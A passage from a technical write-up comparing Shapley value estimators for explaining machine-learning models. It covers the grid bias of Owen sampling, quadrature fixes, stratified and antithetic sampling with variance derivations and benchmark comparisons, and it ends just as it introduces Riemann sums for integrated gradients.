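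The printed grid also has one value too many. It has $Q+1$ values, $0, 1/Q, 2/Q, \dots, 1$, but the last line divides by $QM$. For an additive model, where $e_i$ is constant, this makes every attribution too large by a factor of $(Q+1)/Q$, or 10% at $Q = 10$. Tim Pollmann and Jochen Staudacher report in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (*Complexities* 2(1), article 7, 2026) that the released code uses $Q$ values, and they write the grid as $q_k = k/(Q-1)$ for $k = 0, \dots, Q-1$. This grid still includes both 0 and 1, and its weights add up to 1.

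Computing the two terms of each marginal contribution separately would take $2n$ model evaluations per coalition. Pollmann and Staudacher reduce this to $n+1$ by evaluating the sampled coalition once, then once more for each feature, with only that feature removed if it was present or added if it was absent. In Rozemberczki and colleagues' three-player game, suppose the draw is $\{1,2\}$, which is worth 18. Player 1 contributes $18 - 11 = 7$, player 2 contributes $18 - 7 = 11$ and player 3 contributes $25 - 18 = 7$, using four evaluations. The shortcut does not change the expected value for any feature, because whether $i$ entered the draw is independent of which other features did.

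### The halved version

Okhrati and Lipani's second algorithm, halved Owen sampling, runs the outer loop only from $q = 0$ to $q = 1/2$ and evaluates both each sampled coalition and its complement, the coalition of all the features left out. A feature that enters with probability $q$ stays out with probability $1-q$, so the complement is a valid draw at inclusion probability $1-q$. The algorithm computes all marginal contributions for both coalitions and adds them to the same totals. In the three-player game, the complement of $\{1,2\}$ is $\{3\}$. Player 1 adds $21 - 14 = 7$ to $\{3\}$, player 2 adds $23 - 14 = 9$ to it, and player 3 adds 14 to the empty coalition.

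The procedure follows from folding the integral at its midpoint:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^{1/2} \bigl( e_i(q) + e_i(1-q) \bigr)\, dq.$$

Halved sampling uses half as many random draws but the same number of model evaluations. The printed version again has too many terms. For even $Q$, there are $Q/2 + 1$ values in $0, 1/Q, \dots, 1/2$, and each contributes two terms per draw, so the sum has $Q+2$ terms but is divided by $Q$. On the grid $k/(Q-1)$ with even $Q$, the value $1/2$ does not occur, and pairing $q_k$ with $1 - q_k$ uses every grid value exactly once. Halving can then reduce the noise but cannot change the bias, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated.

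### Noise and grid error

Let $\hat e_i(q_k)$ be the average of the $M$ marginal contributions drawn at $q_k$. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i = \underbrace{\frac1Q \sum_{k=0}^{Q-1} \bigl( \hat e_i(q_k) - e_i(q_k) \bigr)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac1Q \sum_{k=0}^{Q-1} e_i(q_k) - \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq}_{\text{grid error}}.$$

The noise has mean zero because $\hat e_i(q_k)$ is an unbiased estimate of $e_i(q_k)$ at every grid value. The grid error is deterministic, so it is the bias of the estimator. It depends on $Q$ and the shape of $e_i$, but not on $M$.

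The estimate converges to the Shapley value as $Q$ grows, even if $M$ is fixed. The variance of the noise is at most the largest variance of a single marginal contribution divided by $QM$, so it goes to zero as $Q$ grows, and so does the grid error. Raising $M$ alone reduces the noise but not the grid error. Okhrati and Lipani prove convergence when $Q$ and $M$ both grow, but they are too pessimistic in saying that with $M$ fixed at 2, as in all their experiments, the estimate converges only to an approximation.

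For a fixed number of coalitions, a larger $Q$ with $M = 1$ is better than a smaller $Q$ with $M = 2$, because the noise depends mainly on the product $QM$, while the bias falls only as $Q$ rises. Pollmann and Staudacher likewise see no justification for drawing two coalitions per value of $q$. At the ends of the grid, a second draw adds no information, because $q = 0$ always produces the empty coalition and $q = 1$ the full one.

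### The bias of equal weights

A comparison with the trapezoid rule gives the size of the grid error. Let $A$ be the equally weighted average of $e_i$ over the grid and $T$ the trapezoid value on the same points. The spacing is $1/(Q-1)$ and the trapezoid rule halves the two end weights, so

$$T = \frac{1}{Q-1} \left( QA - \frac{e_i(0) + e_i(1)}{2} \right).$$

Solving for $A$ gives

$$A = T + \frac1Q \left( \frac{e_i(0) + e_i(1)}{2} - T \right).$$

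The equal-weight estimate is thus a mixture: it gives weight $(Q-1)/Q$ to the trapezoid value and weight $1/Q$ to the mean of the two end values. The end values have a direct meaning. When $q = 0$, feature $i$ joins the empty coalition, and when $q = 1$, it joins all the others. Owen sampling therefore shifts every attribution toward the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. Since $T$ differs from $\phi_i$ only by a term of order $1/Q^2$, the bias is about

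$$\frac1Q \left( \frac{e_i(0) + e_i(1)}{2} - \phi_i \right),$$

and doubling $Q$ roughly halves it.

The grid can be biased only if three or more features interact. If features interact at most in pairs, $e_i$ is a straight line, so the trapezoid rule is exact and the mean of the end values equals the integral. The grid is then unbiased for every $Q \ge 2$.

Chen and colleagues had reported in 2022 that Owen sampling is biased, but without a proof. Pollmann and Staudacher supply one for $Q = 3$, where the grid consists of 0, 1/2 and 1. The value of $e_i$ at $q = 1/2$ is the Banzhaf value $\beta_i$, so the expected estimate is

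$$\frac13 \bigl( v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) + \beta_i \bigr),$$

and this is not the Shapley value in general. Their counterexample has three players. Coalitions of two or three players are worth 1, and smaller ones are worth 0. By symmetry each Shapley value is 1/3. A player adds 1 when it joins exactly one other player and 0 otherwise, so both end contributions are zero, the Banzhaf value is 1/2 and the expected estimate is 1/6, half the true value.

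They concede that a counterexample at $Q = 3$ proves bias only there, and infer from the form of the estimator that it persists at other values. Their own game confirms this with little extra work. Here $e_i(q) = 2q(1-q)$, and averaging it over the grid gives

$$A = \frac{Q-2}{3(Q-1)} = \frac13 - \frac{1}{3(Q-1)}.$$

This is 1/6 at $Q = 3$, about 0.296 at $Q = 10$ and about 0.330 at $Q = 100$. It is below 1/3 for every finite $Q$.

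Mitchell and colleagues used the trapezoid variant in their implementation of Owen sampling, and Pollmann and Staudacher assume that it is biased too. In the same game, it gives 1/4 with three points, so it is biased, though only half as much. Its bias in this game is $-1/(3(Q-1)^2)$, which shrinks much faster as $Q$ grows.

### Four rules on the ten-feature product

For the ten-feature product, $e_i(q) = q^9$ and the Shapley value of each feature is 0.1. The table lists the value each rule would give with noise-free estimates of $e_i$, and the number of points at which the rule's error first falls below 0.001 (1% of the true value).

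| Rule | Points | Value | Error | Points for an error below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, both ends included | 10 | 0.148 | +0.048 | 402 |
| Trapezoid | 10 | 0.109 | +0.009 | 29 |
| Midpoint | 10 | 0.096 | −0.004 | 20 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |

With equal weights, the point $q = 1$ contributes $\tfrac{1}{10} \times 1 = 0.1$, which equals the Shapley value, and the other nine points add an excess of 0.048. The trapezoid rule reduces the weight of $q = 1$ to 1/18. Switching to it requires no further model evaluations and removes about four fifths of the error.

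At $Q = 10$ and $M = 2$, the squared bias is 0.0023 and the sampling variance is about 0.0018, so the grid accounts for more than half of the expected squared error even with only two coalitions per grid value. Drawing more coalitions at the same ten values mostly concentrates the estimate around 0.148.

### Why Gauss–Legendre quadrature can be exact

Every game can be written in exactly one way as a sum of interactions, $v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} a_T$, where $a_T$ is what the features in $T$ produce together beyond the interactions within its smaller subsets. An interaction counts only when all of its features are present. If they enter independently, this has probability $\prod_{j \in T} p_j$, so

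$$V(p) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} a_T \prod_{j \in T} p_j, \qquad e_i(q) = \sum_{T \ni i} a_T\, q^{|T|-1}.$$

The degree of $e_i$ is at most $n-1$. If no interaction that includes feature $i$ involves more than $d$ features, the degree is at most $d-1$, and $\lceil d/2 \rceil$ Gauss–Legendre points integrate $e_i$ exactly. For example, two points are enough for a model with a thousand features if each interaction involves at most four of them.

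*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) uses the same expansion to prove that the values of $e_i$ at any $n$ distinct points determine the polynomial, and hence its integral. This approach recovers the coefficients by solving a linear system, which amplifies small errors in the values. The appendix of *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) describes this as tolerable for decision trees, where the degree is often below 15, but as an intrinsic problem for models where the degree equals $n-1$ and can reach the hundreds. The problem remains even when the points are chosen carefully. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the integral without recovering the coefficients. Its weights are positive and sum to 1, so errors in the estimates of $e_i$ change the integral by no more than the largest error at any of the points.

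The expected value of a weighted sum of unbiased estimates is the same weighted sum of the true values. Owen sampling is therefore unbiased for any model when it uses $\lceil n/2 \rceil$ Gauss–Legendre points instead of the even grid, although sampling coalitions still adds noise.

#### Tree ensembles

For decision trees, a program can evaluate $e_i(q)$ directly from a formula, which removes the noise. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses this formula in an algorithm called TreeGrad-Shap. Unlike the baseline game, its game averages both branches wherever a tree tests an absent feature, weighting each by the share of training examples that took it. The argument still applies because the diagonal formula holds for any $v$.

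Consider one leaf of the tree. Let $r$ be its predicted value times the share of training examples that reach it. For each feature $j$ tested on the way to the leaf, let $\gamma_j$ be 0 if the input fails one of the tests on $j$, and otherwise 1 divided by the product of the branch shares at those tests. The leaf then contributes $r \prod_{j \in S} \gamma_j$ to the value of coalition $S$. If each feature is present with probability $q$, its average factor is $1 - q + q\gamma_j$, and independence lets the average pass through the product. The leaf's part of the integrand is

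$$r\,(\gamma_i - 1) \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - q + q\gamma_j),$$

where $j$ runs over the other features on the path. Evaluating this takes no sampling, and its degree is one less than the number of distinct features on the path. Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with Linear TreeShap, an earlier method that relies on an ill-conditioned linear system of the kind described above. The numerical error of Linear TreeShap was up to $10^{15}$ times larger.

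In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) give a tighter count of the points needed, based on the number $d$ of distinct features on a path. This number can be much smaller than the tree's depth because a path can test the same feature many times. In one of their models of California house prices, the trees were up to 20 levels deep but no path involved more than eight features, so four points give exact values. In practice they always use eight points, which is exact up to $d = 16$. On deeper trees, they found that the remaining error was below what single-precision arithmetic can represent. On 12 benchmarks with XGBoost, a widely used library for tree ensembles, their method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast on a CPU as TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm. XGBoost's maintainers merged the CPU version to replace TreeSHAP in the release after 3.2.0.

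#### Products of many features

*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to any model that is a product of one-feature factors, or a weighted sum of such products. It obtains $e_i(q)$ by multiplying the average factors as above, rather than estimating it from random coalitions as Okhrati and Lipani do, so only the integral over $q$ remains to be computed.

Exact quadrature is slow with hundreds of thousands of features, and Mohammadi and colleagues derive an error bound for using fewer points. The bound falls geometrically as points are added, and a program can compute it from the factors before evaluating anything. They tested it on a Cox model that predicts patients' relative risk over time from 396,065 features. Exact integration needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per explanation. Between 41 and 53 points were enough to guarantee a quadrature error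 below $10^{-6}$, which cut the time to 0.36 seconds.

The degree of $e_i$ thus sets an upper limit on the number of points needed, but this limit is often very loose. In another test, on four kinds of model with 1,000 features each, the limit was 500 points, but 14 would have been enough for an error of $10^{-6}$ on every input. How strongly $e_i$ bends matters more than the number of features. When most factors are close to 1, as they are for features with little effect, $e_i$ is nearly flat. For the ten-feature product, $e_i$ bends very strongly because each absent feature multiplies the output by zero.

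### Fixed anchor points in shapiq

shapiq, an open-source Python library for Shapley values and interactions, includes an Owen sampler whose design makes the grid bias permanent unless the user intervenes. The user sets a budget of model evaluations and, optionally, a number of "anchor points", the grid values of $q$. The default is ten. The code spaces them evenly from 0 to 1 with both ends included, draws coalitions at each anchor in turn until the budget runs out, averages the marginal contributions at each anchor and returns the plain mean of those averages.

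A larger budget raises $M$ and leaves $Q$ at ten. On the ten-feature product, the result approaches 0.148 for every feature, whether the budget is ten thousand evaluations or ten million. According to the shapiq documentation, more anchor points reduce the bias but make the estimate at each point less accurate. The lower accuracy at each point is no loss overall, because the final mean averages over more points. Each marginal contribution takes two evaluations in this code, so a full pass over ten features and ten anchors takes 200, plus one for the empty coalition. A user with 10,001 evaluations could use 500 anchors, with one draw per anchor for each feature. The bias would fall from 0.048 to about 0.0008, and the noise would be similar to that of 50 passes over ten anchors.

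A budget too small for one full pass causes a different error. The code works upwards from $q = 0$, and if the budget runs out during the first pass, it averages only over the anchors it has reached. With 141 evaluations instead of 201, the ten-feature example stops after $q = 2/3$, and the expected estimate is 0.0045. A full pass takes $20n + 1$ evaluations, which is 15,681 for a 784-pixel image.

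The shapiq library's own example for *OwenSamplingSV* would not reveal the bias. It has eight players, a budget of 200 and the default ten anchors, and its game is a weighted sum plus one interaction between two players. Because there is no interaction among three or more players, $e_i$ is a straight line for every player and the anchors introduce no error.

With a single anchor, the code places it at $q = 1/2$ and so estimates the Banzhaf value. With two anchors, the code returns the average of a feature's contributions when it joins first and when it joins last. This result has no randomness because the coalitions at both ends are fixed.

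### Drawing q at random

Random-q sampling removes the bias by replacing the grid with random values. For each coalition it draws a new $q$ uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, then includes each feature with that probability. Chen and colleagues proposed it, and Pollmann and Staudacher give the proof. Let $\Delta$ be the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the coalition $R$ of other features. For a given $q$ its expected value is $e_i(q)$, and averaging over the uniform distribution of $q$ gives

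$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta) = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}(\Delta \mid q)\, dq = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq = \phi_i.$$

The mean of any number of such draws has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased even with a single coalition. In the three-player counterexample, its expected value is 1/3 regardless of the number of draws.

Pollmann and Staudacher also prove that random-q sampling is the same estimator as drawing coalitions directly with their Shapley weights. A program can therefore skip $q$ and draw a size uniformly from 0 to $n-1$, then a coalition of that size from the features other than $i$. They conclude that sampling through the multilinear extension has no advantage for a black-box model.

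The q-stratified version keeps the values of $q$ spread out. It divides the interval into $Q$ equal parts $I_1, \dots, I_Q$ and draws one $q_k$ uniformly within each. The density of $q_k$ on its part is $Q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac1Q \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \int_{I_k} Q\, e_i(q)\, dq = \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \int_{I_k} e_i(q)\, dq = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq = \phi_i.$$

The midpoint rule uses the same parts but always evaluates $e_i$ at their centres, which leaves an error of the same sign on every run. Choosing each point at random within its part turns that error into noise with mean zero. The proof requires the same number of points in each part, because otherwise some parts would get more weight than their length warrants.

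Pollmann and Staudacher found that drawing $q$ at random, though unbiased, can be less accurate than the biased grid for the same budget, because independent draws leave gaps and clusters that add to the variance.

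## Variance and stratification in subset sampling

Drawing $q$ at random removes the bias of Owen sampling, so all the remaining error is variance. Part of this variance comes from the random value of $q$, and the rest comes from the random choice of features at that value. Spreading the values of $q$ evenly removes nearly all of the variance due to $q$ but leaves the variance due to the choice of features. Stratifying coalitions by size can remove more, but it requires a larger minimum number of model evaluations.

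### The variance of one draw

Let $\Delta$ be the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the coalition $R$ that random-q sampling draws from the other features. $R$ equals a given coalition $S$ with probability $w(S)$, the Shapley weight of $S$, so a single draw has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w(S)\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)^2 - \phi_i^2,$$

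and the average of $\tau$ independent draws has $1/\tau$ of it. Pollmann and Staudacher prove this formula and tested it on voting games with seven players, in which a coalition wins if its members' seats reach a quota. They tried every quota from 1 to 10, with 5,000 runs each, and the measured variances closely matched the formula.

The law of total variance splits $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$ in two. Let $\sigma_i^2(q)$ be the variance of $\Delta$ at a fixed $q$. The mean of $\Delta^2$ at that $q$ is $\sigma_i^2(q) + e_i(q)^2$, so integrating over $q$ and subtracting $\phi_i^2$ gives

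$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \underbrace{\int_0^1 \sigma_i^2(q)\, dq}_{W_i,\ \text{noise at fixed } q} + \underbrace{\int_0^1 \bigl(e_i(q) - \phi_i\bigr)^2 dq}_{B_i,\ \text{variation across } q}.$$

For the ten-feature product, $\Delta$ is 1 with probability $q^9$ and 0 otherwise, so $\sigma_i^2(q) = q^9 - q^{18}$. This gives $W_i = \frac1{10} - \frac1{19} = 0.0474$ and $B_i = \frac1{19} - \frac1{100} = 0.0426$, which add up to 0.09. To estimate the Shapley value of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a user needs 900 coalitions, or 9,900 model evaluations if all ten features share each coalition.

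Player 2 in the three-player game of Rozemberczki and colleagues is a less extreme case. It adds 11 to the empty coalition, 11 to player 1 alone, 9 to player 3 alone and 4 to the two together. The variance of a draw is 9.89, of which 5.67 is noise at fixed $q$ and 4.22 is variation in the mean contribution across $q$.

### Spreading q evenly

Pollmann and Staudacher derive no variance formula for the q-stratified sampler, but the same decomposition, applied within each of its $Q$ parts, yields one:

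$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac1Q \Bigl( W_i + \frac1Q \sum_{k=1}^{Q} \mathrm{Var}_k(e_i) \Bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k(e_i)$ is the variance of $e_i(q)$ when $q$ is uniform on part $k$. In place of $B_i$, the formula has only the variation of $e_i$ inside the parts. On a narrow part $e_i$ is close to a straight line, and a line of slope $e_i'$ over a width of $1/Q$ has variance $e_i'^2/(12Q^2)$. The contribution of $q$ to the total variance therefore falls with $1/Q^3$, while the noise at fixed $q$ falls only with $1/Q$.

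Even a few parts reduce the variance noticeably. With $Q = 10$ on the ten-feature product, the average variance of $e_i$ within a part is 0.0037, compared with 0.0426 on the whole interval, so the variance per draw falls from 0.09 to 0.051. With 100 parts, it is within 0.0001 of 0.0474, the limit for any finer division. A standard deviation of 0.01 then requires about 474 coalitions, compared with 900 without stratification.

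Published results on a trained network suggest a similar saving. Okhrati and Lipani compared Owen sampling with an older method that draws random orders of the features and records what each feature adds when it joins. The features ahead of $i$ in a random order form the coalition $S$ with probability $w(S)$, so the older method has the same variance per draw as random-q sampling. They ran both methods on a network that predicts credit-card default from 15 features and computed the exact Shapley values for 50 customers. With 2,000 draws per feature, the mean squared error was $0.5575 \times 10^{-6}$ for random orders and $0.3184 \times 10^{-6}$ for Owen sampling on 1,000 values of $q$. If the grid bias is negligible at $Q = 1{,}000$, even spacing removed about 43% of the variance, compared with a limit of 47% for the ten-feature product.

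### One coalition per value of q

Suppose a user can afford $D$ coalitions and has to divide them between $Q$ values of $q$ and $M$ coalitions at each, with $QM = D$. If the values of $q$ are independent and uniform, averaging over $M$ coalitions divides the noise at each value by $M$ but leaves the variation across $q$ as it was. The variance is

$$\frac1Q \Bigl( \frac{W_i}{M} + B_i \Bigr) = \frac{W_i + M B_i}{D}.$$

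The variance rises with $M$ unless $e_i$ is constant, in which case $M$ makes no difference. On the ten-feature product, going from $M = 1$ to $M = 2$ raises the variance by 47%, from $0.09/D$ to $0.133/D$.

The same holds for the q-stratified sampler, though the effect on the variance is much smaller. With $M$ coalitions at one random $q$ in each part, the variance is $W_i$ plus $M$ times the average variation of $e_i$ inside a part, all divided by $D$. Cutting every part into $M$ smaller ones, with one coalition in each, removes the factor $M$ and can only reduce the variation inside the parts.

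Reusing $q$ for a second coalition also saves almost no computation, because the program draws one fewer random number but needs the same number of model evaluations. Okhrati and Lipani always used $M = 2$. They considered $Q$ the more important of the two parameters, but wrote that the best choices of both were "yet to be explored".

### Drawing coalitions without q

Random-q sampling is equivalent to drawing coalitions directly with their Shapley weights, which Chen and colleagues noted and Pollmann and Staudacher later proved. The two procedures therefore have the same variance for any game and any number of draws.

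The direct version takes some care when all features share one coalition, because the coalition may already contain the feature in question. Pollmann and Staudacher draw a size uniformly from $0$ to $n$, rather than from $0$ to $n-1$, and then a coalition of that size. Feature $i$ joins $s$ others if the coalition has $s$ members and lacks $i$, or has $s+1$ members and includes $i$. The probability of this is

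$$\frac{1}{n+1} \cdot \frac{n-s}{n} + \frac{1}{n+1} \cdot \frac{s+1}{n} = \frac1n,$$

the same for every $s$, as the Shapley value requires. Each shared coalition takes $n+1$ model evaluations, as in random-q sampling.

### Stratifying by coalition size

Once the program draws sizes directly, it can also fix how often each size occurs. Let $\phi_{i,s}$ be the mean marginal contribution of feature $i$ over all coalitions of $s$ other features. All sizes have equal weight in the Shapley value, so

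$$\phi_i = \frac1n \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \phi_{i,s}.$$

Size-stratified sampling estimates each $\phi_{i,s}$ separately and averages the estimates. With equal numbers of draws per size, its variance per draw is the variance of $\Delta$ among coalitions of the same size, averaged over sizes, so differences between sizes no longer add to it.

Stratifying by coalition size leaves no variance on the ten-feature product. A feature adds 1 to the coalition of all nine others and 0 to every smaller one, so its marginal contribution depends only on the coalition's size. One draw of each size gives nine zeros and a one, whose average is exactly 0.1. The q-stratified sampler with ten draws has a standard deviation of 0.07 on the same problem.

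The reason for the difference is that $q$ does not fix the size. At $q = 0.9$ the number of other features in the coalition averages 8.1, but all nine are present in 39% of draws, and the contribution is 1 in those draws and 0 in the rest. The noise at fixed $q$ always includes this uncertainty. Given the size, all coalitions are equally likely whatever $q$ was, so $q$ affects $\Delta$ only through the size, and the law of total variance gives

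$$W_i = \frac1n \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} \mathrm{Var}(\Delta \mid s) + \int_0^1 \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\phi_{i,|R|} \mid q\bigr)\, dq.$$

Size stratification leaves only the sum over $s$. Even the finest stratification over $q$ also leaves the integral of variances, which cannot be negative, so it never leaves less variance than size stratification. In the three-player game, player 2's contribution varies among coalitions of the same size only at size 1, where player 2 adds 11 when joining player 1 and 9 when joining player 3. Size stratification leaves a variance of 0.33 per draw, while fine stratification over $q$ leaves 5.67.

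Pollmann and Staudacher reach the same conclusion by pointing out that any coalition size can occur in any part of the interval, so dividing the interval separates sizes only weakly. Their theorem that size stratification has no greater variance than q-stratification assumes that the program draws the same number of coalitions of every size and that each feature's actual number of samples per size is close to its expected number. The second assumption matters because their algorithm shares coalitions between features. A coalition of 40 features gives each member a contribution at size 39 and every other feature a contribution at size 40, so the number of samples a given feature has at a given size is random. Their variance formula uses the expected number, which makes it slightly too low, because having fewer samples than expected raises the variance more than having the same number of extra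 samples lowers it.

For a single feature, the variance is lowest when the number of draws at each size is proportional to the standard deviation of $\Delta$ at that size, rather than equal across sizes. A pilot run could estimate these standard deviations. For player 2, the best allocation is one draw each at sizes 0 and 2 and all the others at size 1. When features share their coalitions, they must also share one allocation, though the sizes at which $\Delta$ varies most may differ between features.

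#### Empty strata

Size stratification needs at least one sample for every feature at every size, and shared coalitions do not guarantee this. Suppose the program draws $c$ coalitions of each size. Feature $i$ has no sample at size $s$ if all $c$ coalitions of size $s$ contain it and all $c$ coalitions of size $s+1$ lack it, which happens with probability

$$\Bigl( \frac{s}{n} \cdot \frac{n-s-1}{n} \Bigr)^{c}.$$

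With $c$ coalitions per size, the probability that a given combination of feature and size is empty is about $1/4^c$ at middle sizes. With 100 features there are 10,000 combinations, and summing their probabilities gives an expected 0.73 empty combinations at $c = 6$ and 0.17 at $c = 7$. If empty combinations occur roughly independently, about 48% of runs with six coalitions per size would fill every combination, compared with about 85% of runs with seven.

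This explains a gap in Pollmann and Staudacher's results. On their game with 100 players, they plotted an error only if at least half of the runs had filled every combination, and the curve for size stratification starts at about 70,000 model evaluations. That is close to the number needed for seven coalitions per size, $7 \times 101 \times 101 = 71{,}407$. Random-q and q-stratified sampling return an estimate after a single coalition, which takes 101 evaluations. For an image of 784 pixels, one coalition per size would take 616,225 evaluations.

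A different design covers every combination of feature and subset size with far fewer evaluations. It takes one random order of the features, rotates it so that each feature comes first in turn, and adds the features one at a time along each of the $n$ rotated orders. Every feature occupies every position exactly once, so it has one sample at each size. The design needs $n(n-1) + 2$ evaluations, which is 9,902 for 100 features and 92 for the ten-feature product, where the result is again exactly 0.1. However, the rotated orders overlap, so the contributions at different sizes are not independent and the variance formula for size stratification does not apply to them.

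### Five estimators on five problems

Pollmann and Staudacher compared the samplers on two games from the economics literature and three trained models.

| Problem | Players or features | Value of a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 100 | cost of the longest runway that any member needs |
| Voting | 50 | 1 if the members' seats reach the quota, otherwise 0 |
| Diabetes | 10 | disease progression predicted by gradient-boosted trees |
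| California housing | 8 | house value predicted by a neural network |
| Wine | 13 | probability of one grape variety from a random forest |

For the three models, each absent feature was set to its average over the training data. Every estimator used the same number of model evaluations, apart from rounding, to estimate the Shapley values of all players. The measure of accuracy was the mean squared error against exact or high-precision values, averaged over 250 runs on the airport and voting games and on each model.

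Size-stratified sampling had the lowest error on all five problems. Owen sampling and the q-stratified sampler came next, with about equal errors. Random-q sampling and direct coalition sampling were the least accurate and had equal errors, as expected from the equivalence proof.

The fixed-grid estimator matched an unbiased one despite its bias. A fixed grid has no variation across $q$, so its variance is close to that of the q-stratified sampler. Pollmann and Staudacher measured the bias in a separate test, using 5,000 runs on an airport game with 23 players. It shrank as the budget grew, while the random-q and q-stratified estimates showed no bias.

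The bias was probably too small to matter, because $M$ stayed at 2 while $Q$ grew with the number of evaluations. The squared bias then falls as $1/Q^2$, but the variance falls only as $1/Q$. On the ten-feature product with $M = 2$, the squared bias is larger than the variance at $Q = 10$, but at $Q = 100$ it is 0.000017 against a variance of about 0.00024. The match is therefore weak evidence about implementations such as shapiq's, which by default keeps ten grid values whatever the budget.

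In the experiments, size stratification does better whenever the budget is large enough to sample coalitions of every size. With smaller budgets, the q-stratified sampler is the natural choice because it is unbiased and needs no minimum number of coalitions. Pollmann and Staudacher prefer sampling coalitions directly, but they do not extend this preference to tensor-based methods, which exploit the structure of the multilinear extension.

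### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Antithetic sampling, which Okhrati and Lipani use in halved Owen sampling, pairs each coalition with its complement. Pollmann and Staudacher left it out of their study, but its effect on the variance follows from the same definitions. Let $R$ be a random-q coalition of the features other than $i$, and let $R^c$ contain the other features that $R$ lacks. Since $1-q$ is uniform whenever $q$ is, the marginal contributions $\Delta(R)$ and $\Delta(R^c)$ have the same distribution, and their average has the variance

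$$\tfrac12 \bigl( \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) + \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta(R), \Delta(R^c)) \bigr).$$

The average of two independent draws has variance $\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$. Pairing gives a lower variance exactly when the covariance between the paired draws is negative, that is, when a feature that adds more than usual to a coalition tends to add less than usual to the coalition's complement.

If features interact at most in pairs, a single pair of coalitions gives the exact Shapley value. In the notation of the interaction expansion, feature $i$ then adds $a_{\{i\}} + \sum_{j \in R} a_{\{i,j\}}$ to $R$. Every other feature is in exactly one of $R$ and $R^c$, so

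$$\frac{\Delta(R) + \Delta(R^c)}{2} = a_{\{i\}} + \frac12 \sum_{j \ne i} a_{\{i,j\}} = \phi_i$$

whichever coalition the program draws. For such a model with ten features, 22 evaluations give all ten Shapley values without error.

With larger interactions, some of the variance remains. Split $v$ into an odd part, $v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac12\bigl(v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr)$, which changes sign when a coalition is replaced by its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Writing out the four values of $v$ in a pair shows that

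$$\frac{\Delta(R) + \Delta(R^c)}{2} = v_{\text{odd}}(R \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{odd}}(R).$$

Pairing cancels the even part of the game, which does not affect the Shapley value, but leaves the sampling noise from the odd part.

On the ten-feature product, pairing $R$ with its complement $R^c$ reduces the variance only slightly. The feature adds 1 to $R$ when $R$ contains all nine others, and 1 to $R^c$ when $R$ is empty. These events are mutually exclusive and each has probability 0.1, so the average of a pair is 1/2 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $\frac14 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.040$, which is 11% lower than the 0.045 for two independent draws. The reduction comes almost entirely from covering both $q$ and $1-q$ in every pair. At a fixed $q$, the average covariance is only about $-0.000001$, so a sampler that already spreads $q$ evenly gains practically nothing from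 pairing on this model.

Pairing can also do harm. In Pollmann and Staudacher's three-player counterexample, a player adds 1 only if it joins exactly one other player. Whenever $R$ has one member, so does $R^c$, so the two contributions are always equal. The pair therefore has the same variance as a single draw but takes twice the computation. This is the worst case, because the covariance cannot exceed $\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$.

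The table compares the samplers on three games. Each entry is the variance of the estimate multiplied by the number of draws, with a pair counted as two draws.

| Sampler | Ten-feature product | Player 2, three-player game | Three-player counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random q | 0.090 | 9.89 | 0.222 |
| Random q, antithetic pairs | 0.080 | 2.78 | 0.444 |
| q-stratified, many parts | 0.047 | 5.67 | 0.200 |
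| Size-stratified, equal draws per size | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Pairing does better than q stratification for player 2, because it cancels that player's interaction with player 3 at every value of $q$.

Pairing has mostly helped on trained models. In Okhrati and Lipani's test on credit-card default, halved Owen sampling had a mean squared error of $0.1207 \times 10^{-6}$, 62% below ordinary Owen sampling with the same number of draws. Both versions spread $q$ evenly, so most of this gain must come from the choice of features, which suggests that pairwise interactions matter a good deal in that network. Chen and colleagues found a modest gain on a diabetes model with ten features and a much larger one on a mortality model with 79.

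Pairing also works in KernelSHAP, a popular estimator that fits a linear function to the values of random coalitions. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps in KernelSHAP, and *POLYSHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) reports that paired KernelSHAP is exact when interactions involve at most two features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), which fits a regression to only the odd part of the game, states that pairing is "not guaranteed to outperform non-paired sampling". But in its comparison at 10,000 samples, paired sampling was more accurate on every dataset.

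## Riemann sums for integrated gradients

The only error in estimating integrated gradients comes from replacing the integral with a finite sum, so there is no sampling noise for stratification or pairing to reduce. The size of the error depends on the quadrature rule, the number of steps and how the gradient changes between baseline and input.

### The computation

The user chooses a baseline $x'$ and a quadrature rule, which gives points $t_1, \dots, t_m$ between 0 and 1 and weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that add up to 1. The program then follows five steps.

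1. Set a running total $G_i$ to 0 for every feature.
2. Take the next point $t_k$ and form the input $x' + t_k(x - x')$.
3. Run the model forward on this input and backward from its output, which gives the partial derivatives for all $n$ features at once.
4. Multiply each partial derivative by $w_k$, add it to $G_i$, and return to step 2 until no points remain.
5. Multiply each $G_i$ by $x_i - x'_i$.

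The estimate is

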